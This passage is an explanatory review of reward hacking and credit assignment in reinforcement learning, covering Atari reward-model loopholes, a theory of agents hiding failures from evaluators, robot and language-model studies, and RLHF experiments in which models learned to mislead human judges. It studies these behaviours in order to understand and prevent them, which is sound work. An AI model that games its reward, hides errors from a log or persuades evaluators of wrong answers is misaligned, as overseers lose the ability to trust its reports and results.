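In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when the feedback stops. They trained agents on nine games using comparisons of short clips and an expert's demonstrations, and kept updating the reward model as the agents improved. They then froze the reward models from their most successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch.

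New agents trained with a finished reward model did not do significantly better than the originals in any game, even though a finished model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. Their predicted reward rose dramatically while their real score collapsed, because they had found loopholes that the original agents either never reached or could no longer exploit after new feedback.

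Part of the explanation is that learned rewards can be loosely timed. Ibarz and colleagues found that learned and true rewards agreed better over stretches of 1,000 steps than over stretches of 25. They say this loose timing makes a reward model exploitable in some games. For example, if the model gives a reward slightly before the event that earns the points, an agent may be able to collect the reward, back off and collect it again without ever causing the event.

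So reward given at the wrong time can become reward for the wrong thing. A misplaced reward is harmless as long as the rewards in every episode still add up to the correct total, including in episodes that nobody has seen yet. A model fitted to old episodes doesn't guarantee this, because the agent may later learn to repeat a rewarded step, like the agent that kept reopening the valve for a bonus.

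Human labels caused a different problem in Pong and Breakout. The labellers prioritised hitting the ball over scoring, so an agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball on purpose to get an easy hit when play restarted. Hitting the ball is a step towards scoring, so rewarding earlier steps can mislead an agent just as rewarding results can, if the agent can take the step without getting the result. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labellers punished deaths, which the game's own score doesn't, and the agent became passive.

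Ibarz and colleagues found that agents kept exploiting the reward model only when the feedback was frozen. With continued feedback, performance sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes. Once the exploit became common, clips of it appeared among the comparisons and were labeled as worse, and the updated reward model stopped rewarding it.

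This is good evidence that continued feedback can close loopholes, but most of the labels came from a program that read the true score and so couldn't mistake a worthless clip for a good one. The evaluators of the grasping hand could make that mistake, and their continued feedback didn't prevent it. New judgements correct the reward only if the person making them can recognise the exploit.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happens

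Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turn the problem of the grasping hand into a theory. Each sequence of states $\vec s$ has a true return $G(\vec s)$, but the evaluator sees only observations $O(\vec s)$. From these, the evaluator forms a belief $B(\vec s' \mid O(\vec s))$ about which sequence really occurred, and judges the episode by its expected return:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \sum_{\vec s'} B(\vec s' \mid O(\vec s))\, G(\vec s').$$

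The evaluator's choices otherwise follow the Bradley-Terry formula. With unlimited comparisons, standard reward learning recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant, instead of $G$. It therefore trains the agent to maximise $J_{\text{obs}}$, how good its episodes look on average, instead of $J$, their average true return.

An episode has an overestimation error if it looks better than it is and an underestimation error if it looks worse. Lang and colleagues compare the policy that looks best with the policy that really is best, and define two faults:

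- *Deceptive inflation* means that the average overestimation error and $J_{\text{obs}}$ both rise.
- *Overjustification* means that the average underestimation error and the true return both fall, because the agent gives up real value to make a better impression.

They prove that if the observations depend on the states without any randomness, and neither policy is best by both measures, the policy that looks best must have at least one of these faults. The proof is short. Write $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$ for the average overestimation and underestimation errors. Then

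$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar E^+ - \bar E^- .$$

Moving from the best policy to the best-looking one raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the left side grows, which means that overestimation has risen or underestimation has fallen. In the jammed-lamp example, an evaluator who takes green to mean water overestimates the jamming policy by 0.8 and the opening policy by 0, so jamming meets the definition of deceptive inflation, which doesn't require any intent from the agent.

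Lang and colleagues' main example is an agent that installs software. Installing some drivers is worth 1. The agent can then try to install a second package, which is worth 10 if it works and −5 if it fails. The evaluator reads only a log. The agent can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log, and hiding a failure this way costs the evaluator a further 1. If the log contains nothing about the second package, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure or never tried. With an even chance of success, the policies compare as follows:

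| Policy | True value | How good it looks |
|---|---|---|
| installs both, reports any failure | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| installs both, hides any failure | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Reward learning therefore selects the policy that hides failures. In this example, an evaluator who suspected a hidden failure more than 83 per cent of the time would instead rate honest reporting higher.

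An evaluator that is too sceptical causes the opposite fault. Suppose the second package has only a 10 per cent chance of working, and the evaluator is 90 per cent sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. Stopping after the drivers is worth 1, but the evaluator values it at −4.4. Trying the second package openly is worth −2.5, and the evaluator values it correctly. An agent rewarded on the evaluator's estimates therefore tries the second package when it should stop.

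### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Lang and colleagues propose that engineers who know the evaluator's belief, $B$, look for a return function that explains the choices of someone with that belief, instead of assuming that the evaluator saw everything. In four small tests with a simulated evaluator, standard learning missed the best policy every time, and the adjusted method found it in three. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the choices in that test didn't fully determine the return.

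The jammed lamp shows how this can happen. Suppose the evaluator believes that a green lamp means water 80 per cent of the time and that a dark lamp means none. From their choices, we can learn only that they value a green lamp 0.8 more than a dark one. They might value water at 1 and a green lamp without water at 0, but the choices fit equally well if they value water at 0 and a green lamp without water at 4. A reward learned from the second reading would make jamming the best action by far. Lang and colleagues call this remaining freedom in the values the *ambiguity*. Unlike potential shaping, it can change which policy is best. They give an example in which some of the returns that fit the choices lead to worse behaviour than ignoring the evaluator's blind spot.

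The method also requires engineers to know the belief $B$. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in $B$ cause only small errors in the learned return, but their proof assumes there is no ambiguity. They also acknowledge that in complicated environments, people don't form beliefs about complete sequences of states.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace complete sequences with features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. If engineers know that the evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can credit the praise to grasping instead of to a hand in front of the ball. The ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs about different observations vary enough to separate every possible combination of features. To avoid specifying the beliefs exactly, they suggest using a large pretrained model's internal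 representations, if those representations can express the evaluator's own features. They haven't tested this theoretical proposal.

### When success and failure rise together

When an agent starts to pursue appearances, the real results may improve at first, so engineers may not notice.

Engineers often penalise an agent for moving away from its starting policy $\pi_0$. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy for a single choice is

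$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\beta},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average reward for action $a$. The table applies this to an agent that at first jams the lamp in 1 per cent of episodes and otherwise opens or skips the valve equally often. It trains on the lamp reward.

| Training | Opens the valve | Jams the lamp | Water flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 49.5% | 1% | 55% |
| strong penalty ($\beta = 0.1$) | 95% | 5% | 86% |
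| weak penalty ($\beta = 0.02$) | 25% | 75% | 38% |

Under the strong penalty, water flows far more often than before, but jamming is also five times as common. Both increases come from less skipping. Someone who checked only the water would conclude the reward was working.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in robots. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and a visual reward model called Robometer scored its attempts. Training on these scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but the arm also failed by opening the wrong drawer 10.9 points more often. When the simulator's record of task completion served as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error. On a real robot, the trained policies opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 per cent of trials, compared with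 8.3 per cent before training.

The usual test of a reward model, which compares its scores for a random success and a random failure, didn't reveal the problem. Robometer scored the success higher 85 per cent of the time, but most of the failures were attempts that made no progress, which are easy to score. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the figure dropped to 54 per cent, barely better than guessing.

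Luo and colleagues derive a rule from the same formula: an outcome becomes more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. Engineers can therefore test before training whether a wrong outcome is likely to become more common, by scoring a sample of the untrained robot's attempts. In a second task, the robot had to stack a particular cube, and Luo and colleagues predicted which of three arrangements would make wrong stacks more common. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and didn't rise in the other two. The rule predicted correctly in all nine studies where they tried it. However, somebody has to think of the wrong outcome first and pick out examples of it, and an exploit that the untrained robot never produces wouldn't appear in the sample. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) reports a probe that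 forecasts reward hacking in language models while it is still rare.

Luo and colleagues also tried a repair. They redrew the pictures of each attempt so that every object not named in the instruction was back in its original place, then had Robometer score the new pictures. A robot that opened the wrong drawer now appeared to have opened nothing. Success rose by 14.1 points, and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9 points, which was not significant. The repair works because it changes the totals of the misleading episodes. For the jammed lamp, the equivalent would be to score each episode by the colour an untouched lamp would have shown. This kind of repair requires engineers to have a way to reconstruct the scene and to know which changes shouldn't count.

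### Repairing a reward with comparisons

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* presents a more general way to change the totals, which is to learn a correction and add it at each step to a proxy reward written by an engineer. One of the four test tasks is much like the jammed lamp. An agent has to water tomatoes in a small grid, but if it steps onto a sprinkler, all the tomatoes look watered and the proxy rewards the agent as if they were. In another task, self-driving cars have to keep traffic flowing on a motorway. The proxy rewards average speed, so the cars learn to block the slip road so that no other cars can join.

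The method trains an agent on the current reward, pairs its trajectories with those of a reference policy, and collects preferences between them. It then fits the correction to these preferences using the Bradley-Terry formula and two penalties. One penalty discourages corrections where the proxy ranked a pair correctly. The other applies where the proxy ranked a pair wrongly, and discourages changes to the preferred trajectory's reward, so most of the correction is subtracted from the reward of the worse one. Both penalties fade over time, in case the proxy was too harsh rather than too generous.

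For the jammed lamp, the reference policy could be one that opens the valve. The proxy gives 1 to both a jammed episode and an episode with an open valve and a green lamp, but someone who has checked the pipe will prefer the second if the jammed episode had no water. Lowering the reward for green would also lower the preferred episode's reward, which the penalty discourages. The method therefore has to subtract reward from something that occurs only in the jammed episode, such as the jamming itself. The contrast between the two episodes helps assign credit, but it doesn't distinguish among several steps that all occur only in the bad episode.

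After two rounds of corrections, agents trained this way did substantially better than every alternative in three of the four tasks, and matched the best alternative in the traffic task. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and keeping the agent close to the reference policy. Even a randomly initialised reference policy was enough to match or beat the alternatives. But in a task about giving insulin to a diabetic patient, much longer training on the repaired reward made performance worse, so some loopholes probably remained.

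The paper also proves that once a new round of corrections no longer changes the agent's policy, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that people judge by regret, make no mistakes and compare every possible pair. The experiments used simulated labels based on total reward, with some random errors.

Those labels came from the true reward, so the simulated judge always knew which tomatoes had really been watered. The method therefore corrects an engineer's mistake by relying on an evaluator who doesn't share it. If the evaluator also judged by the lamp, their preferences would agree with the proxy on average, and the comparisons would provide no evidence for penalising jamming.

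## Does the same happen when language models learn from feedback?

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, each token is an action, the text so far is the state, and the finished answer is the trajectory. People or programs usually judge only the finished answer, so training has to divide one score among hundreds or thousands of tokens.

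Text differs from the valve example because the state contains everything the model has written, so a reward model always receives the early decision as well as the result. Also, unless the model uses outside tools, the only randomness is in how it samples tokens. If a sound plan ends in a wrong answer, the model made a mistake after the plan. A late penalty then falls on a real mistake instead of the bad luck that was penalized in the valve example.

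### Three ways to pass a score to the tokens

Suppose a model picks a method for a maths problem in the first line of its answer and states a result in the last. Using the same numbers as the valve example, suppose it picks a sound method half the time. The sound method leads to the right result in 90 per cent of answers, and the other method in 20 per cent. A right result scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.

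Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train chatbots on people's judgements. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) explains that the reward model scores the finished answer and the last token receives the whole score. Every other token receives only a penalty for drifting away from the original model. But the usual training algorithm, PPO, also trains a value function, which predicts the final score from the text so far. PPO credits tokens by how much this prediction changes, so credit can reach the first line even though the reward comes at the end.

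Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a value function. Like the *SeekJudge* framework, it credits each attempt with the difference between its score and the group's average. It then spreads this credit evenly over the whole answer (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026, *RREDCoT*).

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, has neither a value function nor a separate reward model. The reward is implicit in how far training has moved the model's probabilities $\pi$ from those of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it is, up to a scale factor,

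$$\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} .$$

A token has a positive reward if training made it more probable. The table shows the credit in each case, assuming an accurate value function, a large group for GRPO, and unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry formula for DPO.

| Answer | Value function: method, result | GRPO: every token | DPO: method, result |
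|---|---|---|---|
| sound method, right result | +0.35, +0.10 | +0.45 | +0.27, +0.07 |
| sound method, wrong result | +0.35, −0.90 | −0.55 | +0.27, −0.93 |
| other method, right result | −0.35, +0.80 | +0.45 | −0.37, +0.70 |
| other method, wrong result | −0.35, −0.20 | −0.55 | −0.37, −0.30 |

GRPO's credit is noisy but not biased towards the ending. In a tenth of all answers, it rewards the unsound method because the result is correct. But the average credit is 0.35 for the sound method and zero for a filler word unrelated to the result.

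DPO's figures are close to the value function's, although its loss depends only on each answer's total reward. This is because a model's probabilities for complete answers determine its probabilities for each token, so reward can't be moved from one token to another. A token that the starting model was already certain to write can't earn a positive reward, because its probability can't rise, so when a result follows inevitably from the method, the credit has to go to the method.

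So none of the three methods has to favour the ending just because the score arrives there. How well they work in practice depends on how accurate the learned predictions are.

### Scoring half an answer

Standard reward models are poor at judging unfinished text. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tested how often they pick the better of two answers when given only the first half of each. A model with 8 billion parameters was right 52.0 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, compared with 90.3 per cent for complete answers. Across seven models, accuracy on half-answers ranged from 48.0 to 60.1 per cent. The usual training uses only the model's output at the last token, so it doesn't train the model to produce sensible outputs at earlier tokens.

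This is a problem for *RED* (2024), which rewards each token with the change it makes in an existing reward model's score, much as RUDDER uses changes in its forecast. If the scores are close to noise until the end of the response, most of the credit will also be close to noise.

Nikulkov adds two terms to the training loss. One pulls the output at every token towards the final score, and the other pulls it towards the output at the next token. These are the two usual ways to train a value function, so the output at each token comes to approximate the expected final score. Accuracy on half-answers rose to 74.3 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 60.1 to 88.9 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter one. Accuracy on complete answers barely changed. In one example, an answer listing Fibonacci numbers had 10 instead of 8. The score fell sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered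 as correct numbers followed.

But better scores for partial answers did not produce a better chatbot. Nikulkov used the new reward model as the starting point for PPO's value function, and another language model compared the resulting answers with those from standard training. It rated the new answers better in 33.7 per cent of cases and the standard ones better in 34.3 per cent. Training did become more efficient, as a version that used one frozen network as both reward model and value function cut peak memory by 27 per cent and the time per training step by 19 per cent. An ordinary value function needs only 20 to 30 training steps to become accurate, so poor early predictions may not do lasting harm. One would not expect lasting harm from a fault that affects only the timing of reward.

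### Attention as a guide to credit

Chan and colleagues had tried a cheaper way to spread the score in 2024. When a reward model computes the score at the last token, its attention weights measure how much it draws on each earlier one. They average these weights over the last layer and give token $t$ the reward

$$\hat r_t = \beta\,\alpha_t\,r ,$$

where $r$ is the score of the whole answer, $\alpha_t$ is the token's share of the attention, and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. The last token also receives the remaining $(1-\beta)\,r$, so the total stays the same.

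The best policy doesn't change, simply because every answer keeps the same total reward. Chan and colleagues instead use potential shaping to prove this, but their potential includes the score of the finished answer, which a partial answer doesn't determine unless the model always completes it in the same way.

They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write positive film reviews. With attention-based credit, it reached the standard method's highest reward in fewer than half as many steps. To test whether the attention weights mattered, they also shared the score equally among the tokens. The table gives the average reward during training.

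| Task | Attention-based credit | Equal shares | Reward on the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive film reviews | 8.32 | 6.60 | 7.21 |
| summaries | 9.18 | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| dialogue | 6.55 | 6.44 | 5.78 |

In dialogue, dividing the reward equally among tokens produced most of the gain, so the benefit came mainly from giving reward more often rather than from finding the right tokens. In the film reviews, dividing it by attention clearly did better than equal shares. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that, as with *Hindsight PRIORs*, mistakes receive credit of the same sign as the rest of the answer.

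Screening off can also make attention a poor guide to credit, because the reward model may be able to predict the score using only a last line that states the result. When Nikulkov later tested methods for locating mistakes in mathematical reasoning, attention-based credit did much worse than two other methods that also learn only from final answers.

### Finding the first wrong step

A process reward model scores each step of a piece of reasoning. Having people mark every step to train one is expensive, so many researchers try to learn the step scores from whether the final answer is correct. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) divides earlier attempts into two kinds. Some train the step scores so that their sum or average matches the result. Others have a language model continue from each step many times and score the step by how often the model reaches the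 right answer.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports that scores from such continuations can mislead. A wrong step gets a high score if the model later corrects it, and a correct step gets a low score if the model goes wrong afterwards. These scores are mistaken as labels of whether each step is right, but they can be accurate estimates of the step's effect on the outcome, because an error that the model always corrects does not change the outcome.

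Jia and colleagues wanted to locate the errors within a piece of reasoning. Let $p_t$ be the predicted probability that the first $t$ steps contain an error. Reasoning is wrong if any step is wrong, so they first used the largest $p_t$ as the prediction for the whole answer. The model soon gave the same trivial value at every step before the last, and only its final prediction was meaningful. The complete text is enough to predict the label, so the model could fit the labels without making useful predictions at earlier steps.

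This study is closer to the valve example than any of the robot experiments, because the labels covered whole episodes, the mistakes came early, and the researchers checked where the prediction appeared. The result is good evidence that whole-answer labels can leave all the credit at the end. It doesn't show that the model rewarded the wrong thing. The complete text still contains the early mistake, so the model may have detected it and reflected it in the prediction only at the last step.

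To prevent the collapse, Jia and colleagues replaced the largest $p_t$ with a weighted average,

$$\hat p = \sum_t w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}} .$$

The weighted average is close to the largest value when $\alpha$ is small and close to the plain average when $\alpha$ is large. Suppose an answer has five steps and the first error is in step 3. The correct predictions are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and the collapsed model gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. Taking the largest value gives 1 for both. With $\alpha = 1$, the weighted average is 0.80 for the correct predictions and 0.40 for the collapsed ones, so marking the error earlier now improves the fit.

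The model would fit this answer even better if it marked all five steps as wrong. It doesn't do so because right answers often begin the same way, and marking their openings as wrong makes the fit worse. Jia and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a small enough $\alpha$, the true labels are the single best solution. The proof assumes that no error-free opening is overwhelmingly more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

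The ProcessBench benchmark tests this skill in mathematics. A model has to identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on those without.

| Tested by | How the model learned its step scores | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | weighted average of error probabilities | 40.2 |
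| Jia and colleagues | DPO's implicit rewards | 32.5 |
| Jia and colleagues | continuations from each step | 27.8 |
| Nikulkov | scores trained to predict the final score | 44.9 |
| Nikulkov | DPO's implicit rewards | 43.2 |
| Nikulkov | attention weights | 24.7 |
| Nikulkov | marks on individual steps | 78.3 |

The two groups of results aren't comparable because the researchers started from different language models and used different training data. Implicit rewards scored 43.2 in one test and 32.5 in the other. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), implicit rewards scored only 23.8, or 25.4 when the score covered just the current step instead of all the text so far. Jia and colleagues also chose $\alpha$ by its performance on one part of ProcessBench, so their result did depend slightly on step labels.

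The model trained on labels for individual steps has 72 billion parameters, nine times as many as the others Nikulkov tested, so its size may explain part of its lead. But *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that a model trained on automatically generated step labels scored very low on this benchmark, and concluded that step annotations remain particularly important for it.

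Part of the gap may arise because language models sometimes reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which a label based on the answer then treats as sound. In another experiment, Jia and colleagues took solutions in which people had marked every step and combined the marks into one label per solution. With these cleaner labels and $\alpha = 0.2$, their method performed nearly as well as a model trained on the individual marks. So one label for a whole solution can contain nearly enough information to find the errors, if it is based on the reasoning and not just the answer.

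A low F1 score therefore doesn't prove that credit went to the wrong step. The label may measure the reasoning poorly, or the model may be predicting the chance of success, as Nikulkov's does. A good prediction shouldn't drop at an error that the writer is likely to correct.

Plots of single solutions are a little more specific. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) describes an outcome-trained model whose step scores fluctuated with little relation to which steps were correct. Another model could give high rewards even after a fatal error, which a good forecast would not do. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the largest drop in a learned reward to estimate where the first error occurs. In one plotted solution, the reward drops sharply at the first wrong equation. These are only a few illustrations, from papers that each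 propose their own method.

### RUDDER's idea for long reasoning

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens of working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Ielanskyi and colleagues apply RUDDER's principle to this text, but use the language model itself to make the forecasts. Their method, RREDCoT, splits the working at markers such as line breaks. It then merges neighbouring pieces, starting with those whose tokens were most predictable, until it has the desired number of segments.

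After each segment $t$, the method measures two probabilities. One, $R_t$, is the probability that the model would give the known correct answer if it stopped thinking there. The other, $v_t$, is the probability that it would write out a reference solution. A segment's share of the score is proportional to

$$(R_t - R_{t-1}) + (v_t - v_{t-1}) .$$

The first term mostly rewards finishing the calculation. A model that has chosen a sound method may still be unable to state the answer, so $R_t$ hardly changes until the calculation is nearly done. The second term can credit the choice of method, but only if the reference solution uses the same method. Ielanskyi and colleagues accept that the estimate could be nonsensical when a problem has several very different solutions, but they assume such problems are rare.

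They trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 500 steps and compared the result with GRPO. AIME is an American mathematics competition.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.2% | 85.0% | 90.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 42.9% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| AIME 2026 | 26.7% | 44.2% | 47.5% |
| Minerva | 90.6% | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| MATH-500 | 78.1% | 80.4% | 82.3% |

RREDCoT did better on four of the five tests, by small margins. Its lead on the 2024 AIME test, which has 30 questions, was fewer than two questions. Its training runs took 1.5 to 2 times as much computation as runs without redistribution.

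Better placement may not have caused the gains. GRPO learned from a check of whether the answer was right, whereas RREDCoT seems to have learned from the probability of the right answer, a more detailed score. The main run also scaled the shares so that their absolute values added up to 1, which would not have preserved the total if some segments had negative shares.

Ielanskyi and colleagues also compared RREDCoT's shares of credit with estimates of the value after each segment, which they made by having the model finish the reasoning many times. The shares correlated fairly well with these estimates, especially near the end of the reasoning. Measuring how the output changes when a segment is removed gave quite different results. The correlation is evidence that RREDCoT approximates the change in value, but nobody compared the segments it credited most with the places where the reasoning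 succeeded or failed.

### Corrections and conversations

The danger of dividing a score carelessly is easy to show when there are only two steps to credit. In *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit*, Tian, Tang and Wu (2026) trained a model to write a program that draws a given picture. The model sees what its program drew and then writes a corrected version. The first program scores $S_0$ and the corrected one scores $S_1$. The correction's reward is the improvement, $S_1 - S_0$, and the first program's reward is the final score, $S_1$.

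If the first program also earned only the improvement, the model would earn more reward by starting badly. A first attempt scoring 0.2 followed by a correction scoring 0.8 would earn more than two attempts scoring 0.8. The reward would be misplaced and would also reinforce the wrong behaviour, because the first program's total would leave out its own score.

After training with the credit assignment that Tian and colleagues chose, 92.70 per cent of their model's first programs ran successfully, compared with 88.25 per cent after the same amount of further GRPO training. But their model also practised correcting programs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of credit assignment.

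Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did isolate it in *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, a study of conversations between two agents. Each scenario has two versions that differ in one private fact. In one scenario, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a client pitch. No plan is right in both versions, because in the first Maya can attend and wants Leo to review a slide, while in the second she can't, so Leo has to present.

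After each turn, the training program prompts the agent, outside the conversation, for the plan it would record. Before Leo learns whether Maya can attend, the plan is the same in both versions and is wrong in at least one. If Leo asks and Maya answers, the plans can differ. The method rewards a turn for making the plan fit its own version, with an extra reward if the other version's plan would not have fit. It subtracts these rewards from the reward at the end, so each conversation's total reward stays the same.

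A conversation counts as a verified success if the plan works for both people and the conversation supports it. The agent's success rate on 240 test tasks rose from 20.4 per cent before training to 28.3 per cent afterwards, compared with 25.0 per cent for PPO and 26.3 per cent for GRPO. When Kang and colleagues shuffled the credit among the turns, the rate fell to 26.3 per cent, as one would expect if the timing of credit mattered. But the difference is only five tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

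### Answers that convinced people

None of these methods helps if the score favours answers that merely look right. In the best-known experiment on this problem, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models on two tasks and then asked people to judge the answers under time pressure (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024).

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The reward came from a reward model trained either on people's judgements of such arguments or on general chatbot comparisons. In the programming task, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest available tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because their evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

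Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each reading question, and ten programming students had ten minutes for each program. None of them knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training. The table compares their judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
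| reading, general comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more correct than before. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. In the programming task, evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain it either. The error rate rose for between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the experiment, which means the result wasn't caused by a few gullible people.

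After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests more often. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests. Before training, the model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

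Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models became more correct, and approval of their wrong answers rose much less. In the reading task, however, the reward did not depend on the models' arguments, and evaluators often found the arguments unconvincing and chose "unsure". Approval of wrong answers may have risen less in that task partly because the models were not trained to argue persuasively.

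Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. They say the bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. In their post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, they say they don't question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

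The figures are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. But the objection is to how the models were trained, so the evaluators' mistakes may still be a fair measure of how convincing those models were.

### A bad measure or misplaced credit?

The programming experiment is easier to interpret because the reward came directly from running two tests, without a reward model trained to predict what people liked. Passing these simple tests was a visible consequence that a wrong program could also produce, just as a jammed lamp could show green, so the fault was in the measure of success.

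Wen and colleagues changed that measure in their comparison run, which rewarded a program only if it passed every test (34 on average). The programs became more correct, and evaluators got better at judging how far to trust them. So adding tests can fix the measure even if credit is still assigned to tokens in the same way. But a program only has to pass the tests that were included. The doubts raised in the re-examination about the training also apply to this run.

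The results of the reading experiments have two possible explanations. The people whose judgements trained the reward model may have approved of wrong answers because the arguments contained quotations, which would make their approval a bad measure of correctness. Or they may have judged well, but the reward model learned to reward quotations because these often accompanied good arguments. That would be misplaced credit, like the reward for red boxes. Training on true correctness removed both the human judgements and the learned reward model, so the comparison can't show which was responsible. An experiment could test this by keeping the reward model but training it on correct labels. If the language model still learned to invent quotations, the problem would be in the reward model.

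Ratings can differ widely from results even when no model is trained on the ratings. Kang and colleagues had a language model rate conversations by thirteen models for how well the speaker achieved its goal. Of the conversations that scored at least 8 out of 10, 36 per cent were not verified successes. For example, Leo might tell Maya not to worry because he'll take over, which sounds helpful but is wrong if she can give the presentation herself.

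The ratings also ranked models differently from their success rates. GPT-5.6 Luna had a slightly higher average rating than Gemini 3.7 Flash (9.61 against 9.54) but succeeded in only 52.1 per cent of tasks, compared with 82.5 per cent for Gemini. The ratings were therefore a poor measure of success, but these results are not evidence about how credit is assigned, because no score had to be divided among turns.

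The verified measure can also be wrong. A program checks the plan, but a language model judges whether the conversation supports it, and people in a small pilot agreed with that judgment 82 per cent of the time. An agent trained on the verified outcome could therefore learn to exploit the language model's mistakes, but it would gain less from this than an agent trained on the ratings, because most of its reward depends on whether the plan works.

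## Is it safer to judge decisions or results?

When people judge an episode by its result, which is called *outcome feedback*, the agent can earn reward by jamming the lamp. They could instead judge the steps the agent took, which is called *process feedback*. Suppose a judge gives a reward of 1 for opening the valve and nothing for any other action, whatever the lamp does. Jamming the lamp then earns nothing, so training doesn't reinforce it.

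Adding two more actions to the example shows the drawbacks. The agent can start a pump that makes water flow 98 per cent of the time but is unfamiliar to the judge. It can also turn a dummy handle that looks like the valve but does nothing.

| Action at step 1 | Chance of water | Average reward for a green lamp | Reward for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| opens the valve | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| jams the lamp | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0 |
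| starts the pump | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| turns the dummy handle | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |

An agent trained on the lamp will jam it. Training on the judge's view of the decision prevents this, but the agent will never learn to use the pump and has no reason to prefer the valve to the dummy handle. Which feedback is safer therefore depends on whether the judge is better at recognising good steps or good results.

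### Marking the steps in mathematics

Researchers have mostly compared the two kinds of feedback in mathematics, where answers are easy to check. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on school word problems. For outcome feedback, they had the model write 96 solutions to each problem and trained it on those that reached the right answer. For process feedback, they trained it to imitate human-written solutions.

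They also trained two reward models to choose among the 96 solutions. One learned to predict whether the final answer would be right, and the other learned from solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake. To measure faulty reasoning, people checked the steps behind 200 right answers from each system.

| Training | How the system picks a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
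|---|---|---|---|
| final answers | most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| human solutions | most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| final answers | reward model for answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| human solutions | reward model for answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| human solutions | reward model for steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

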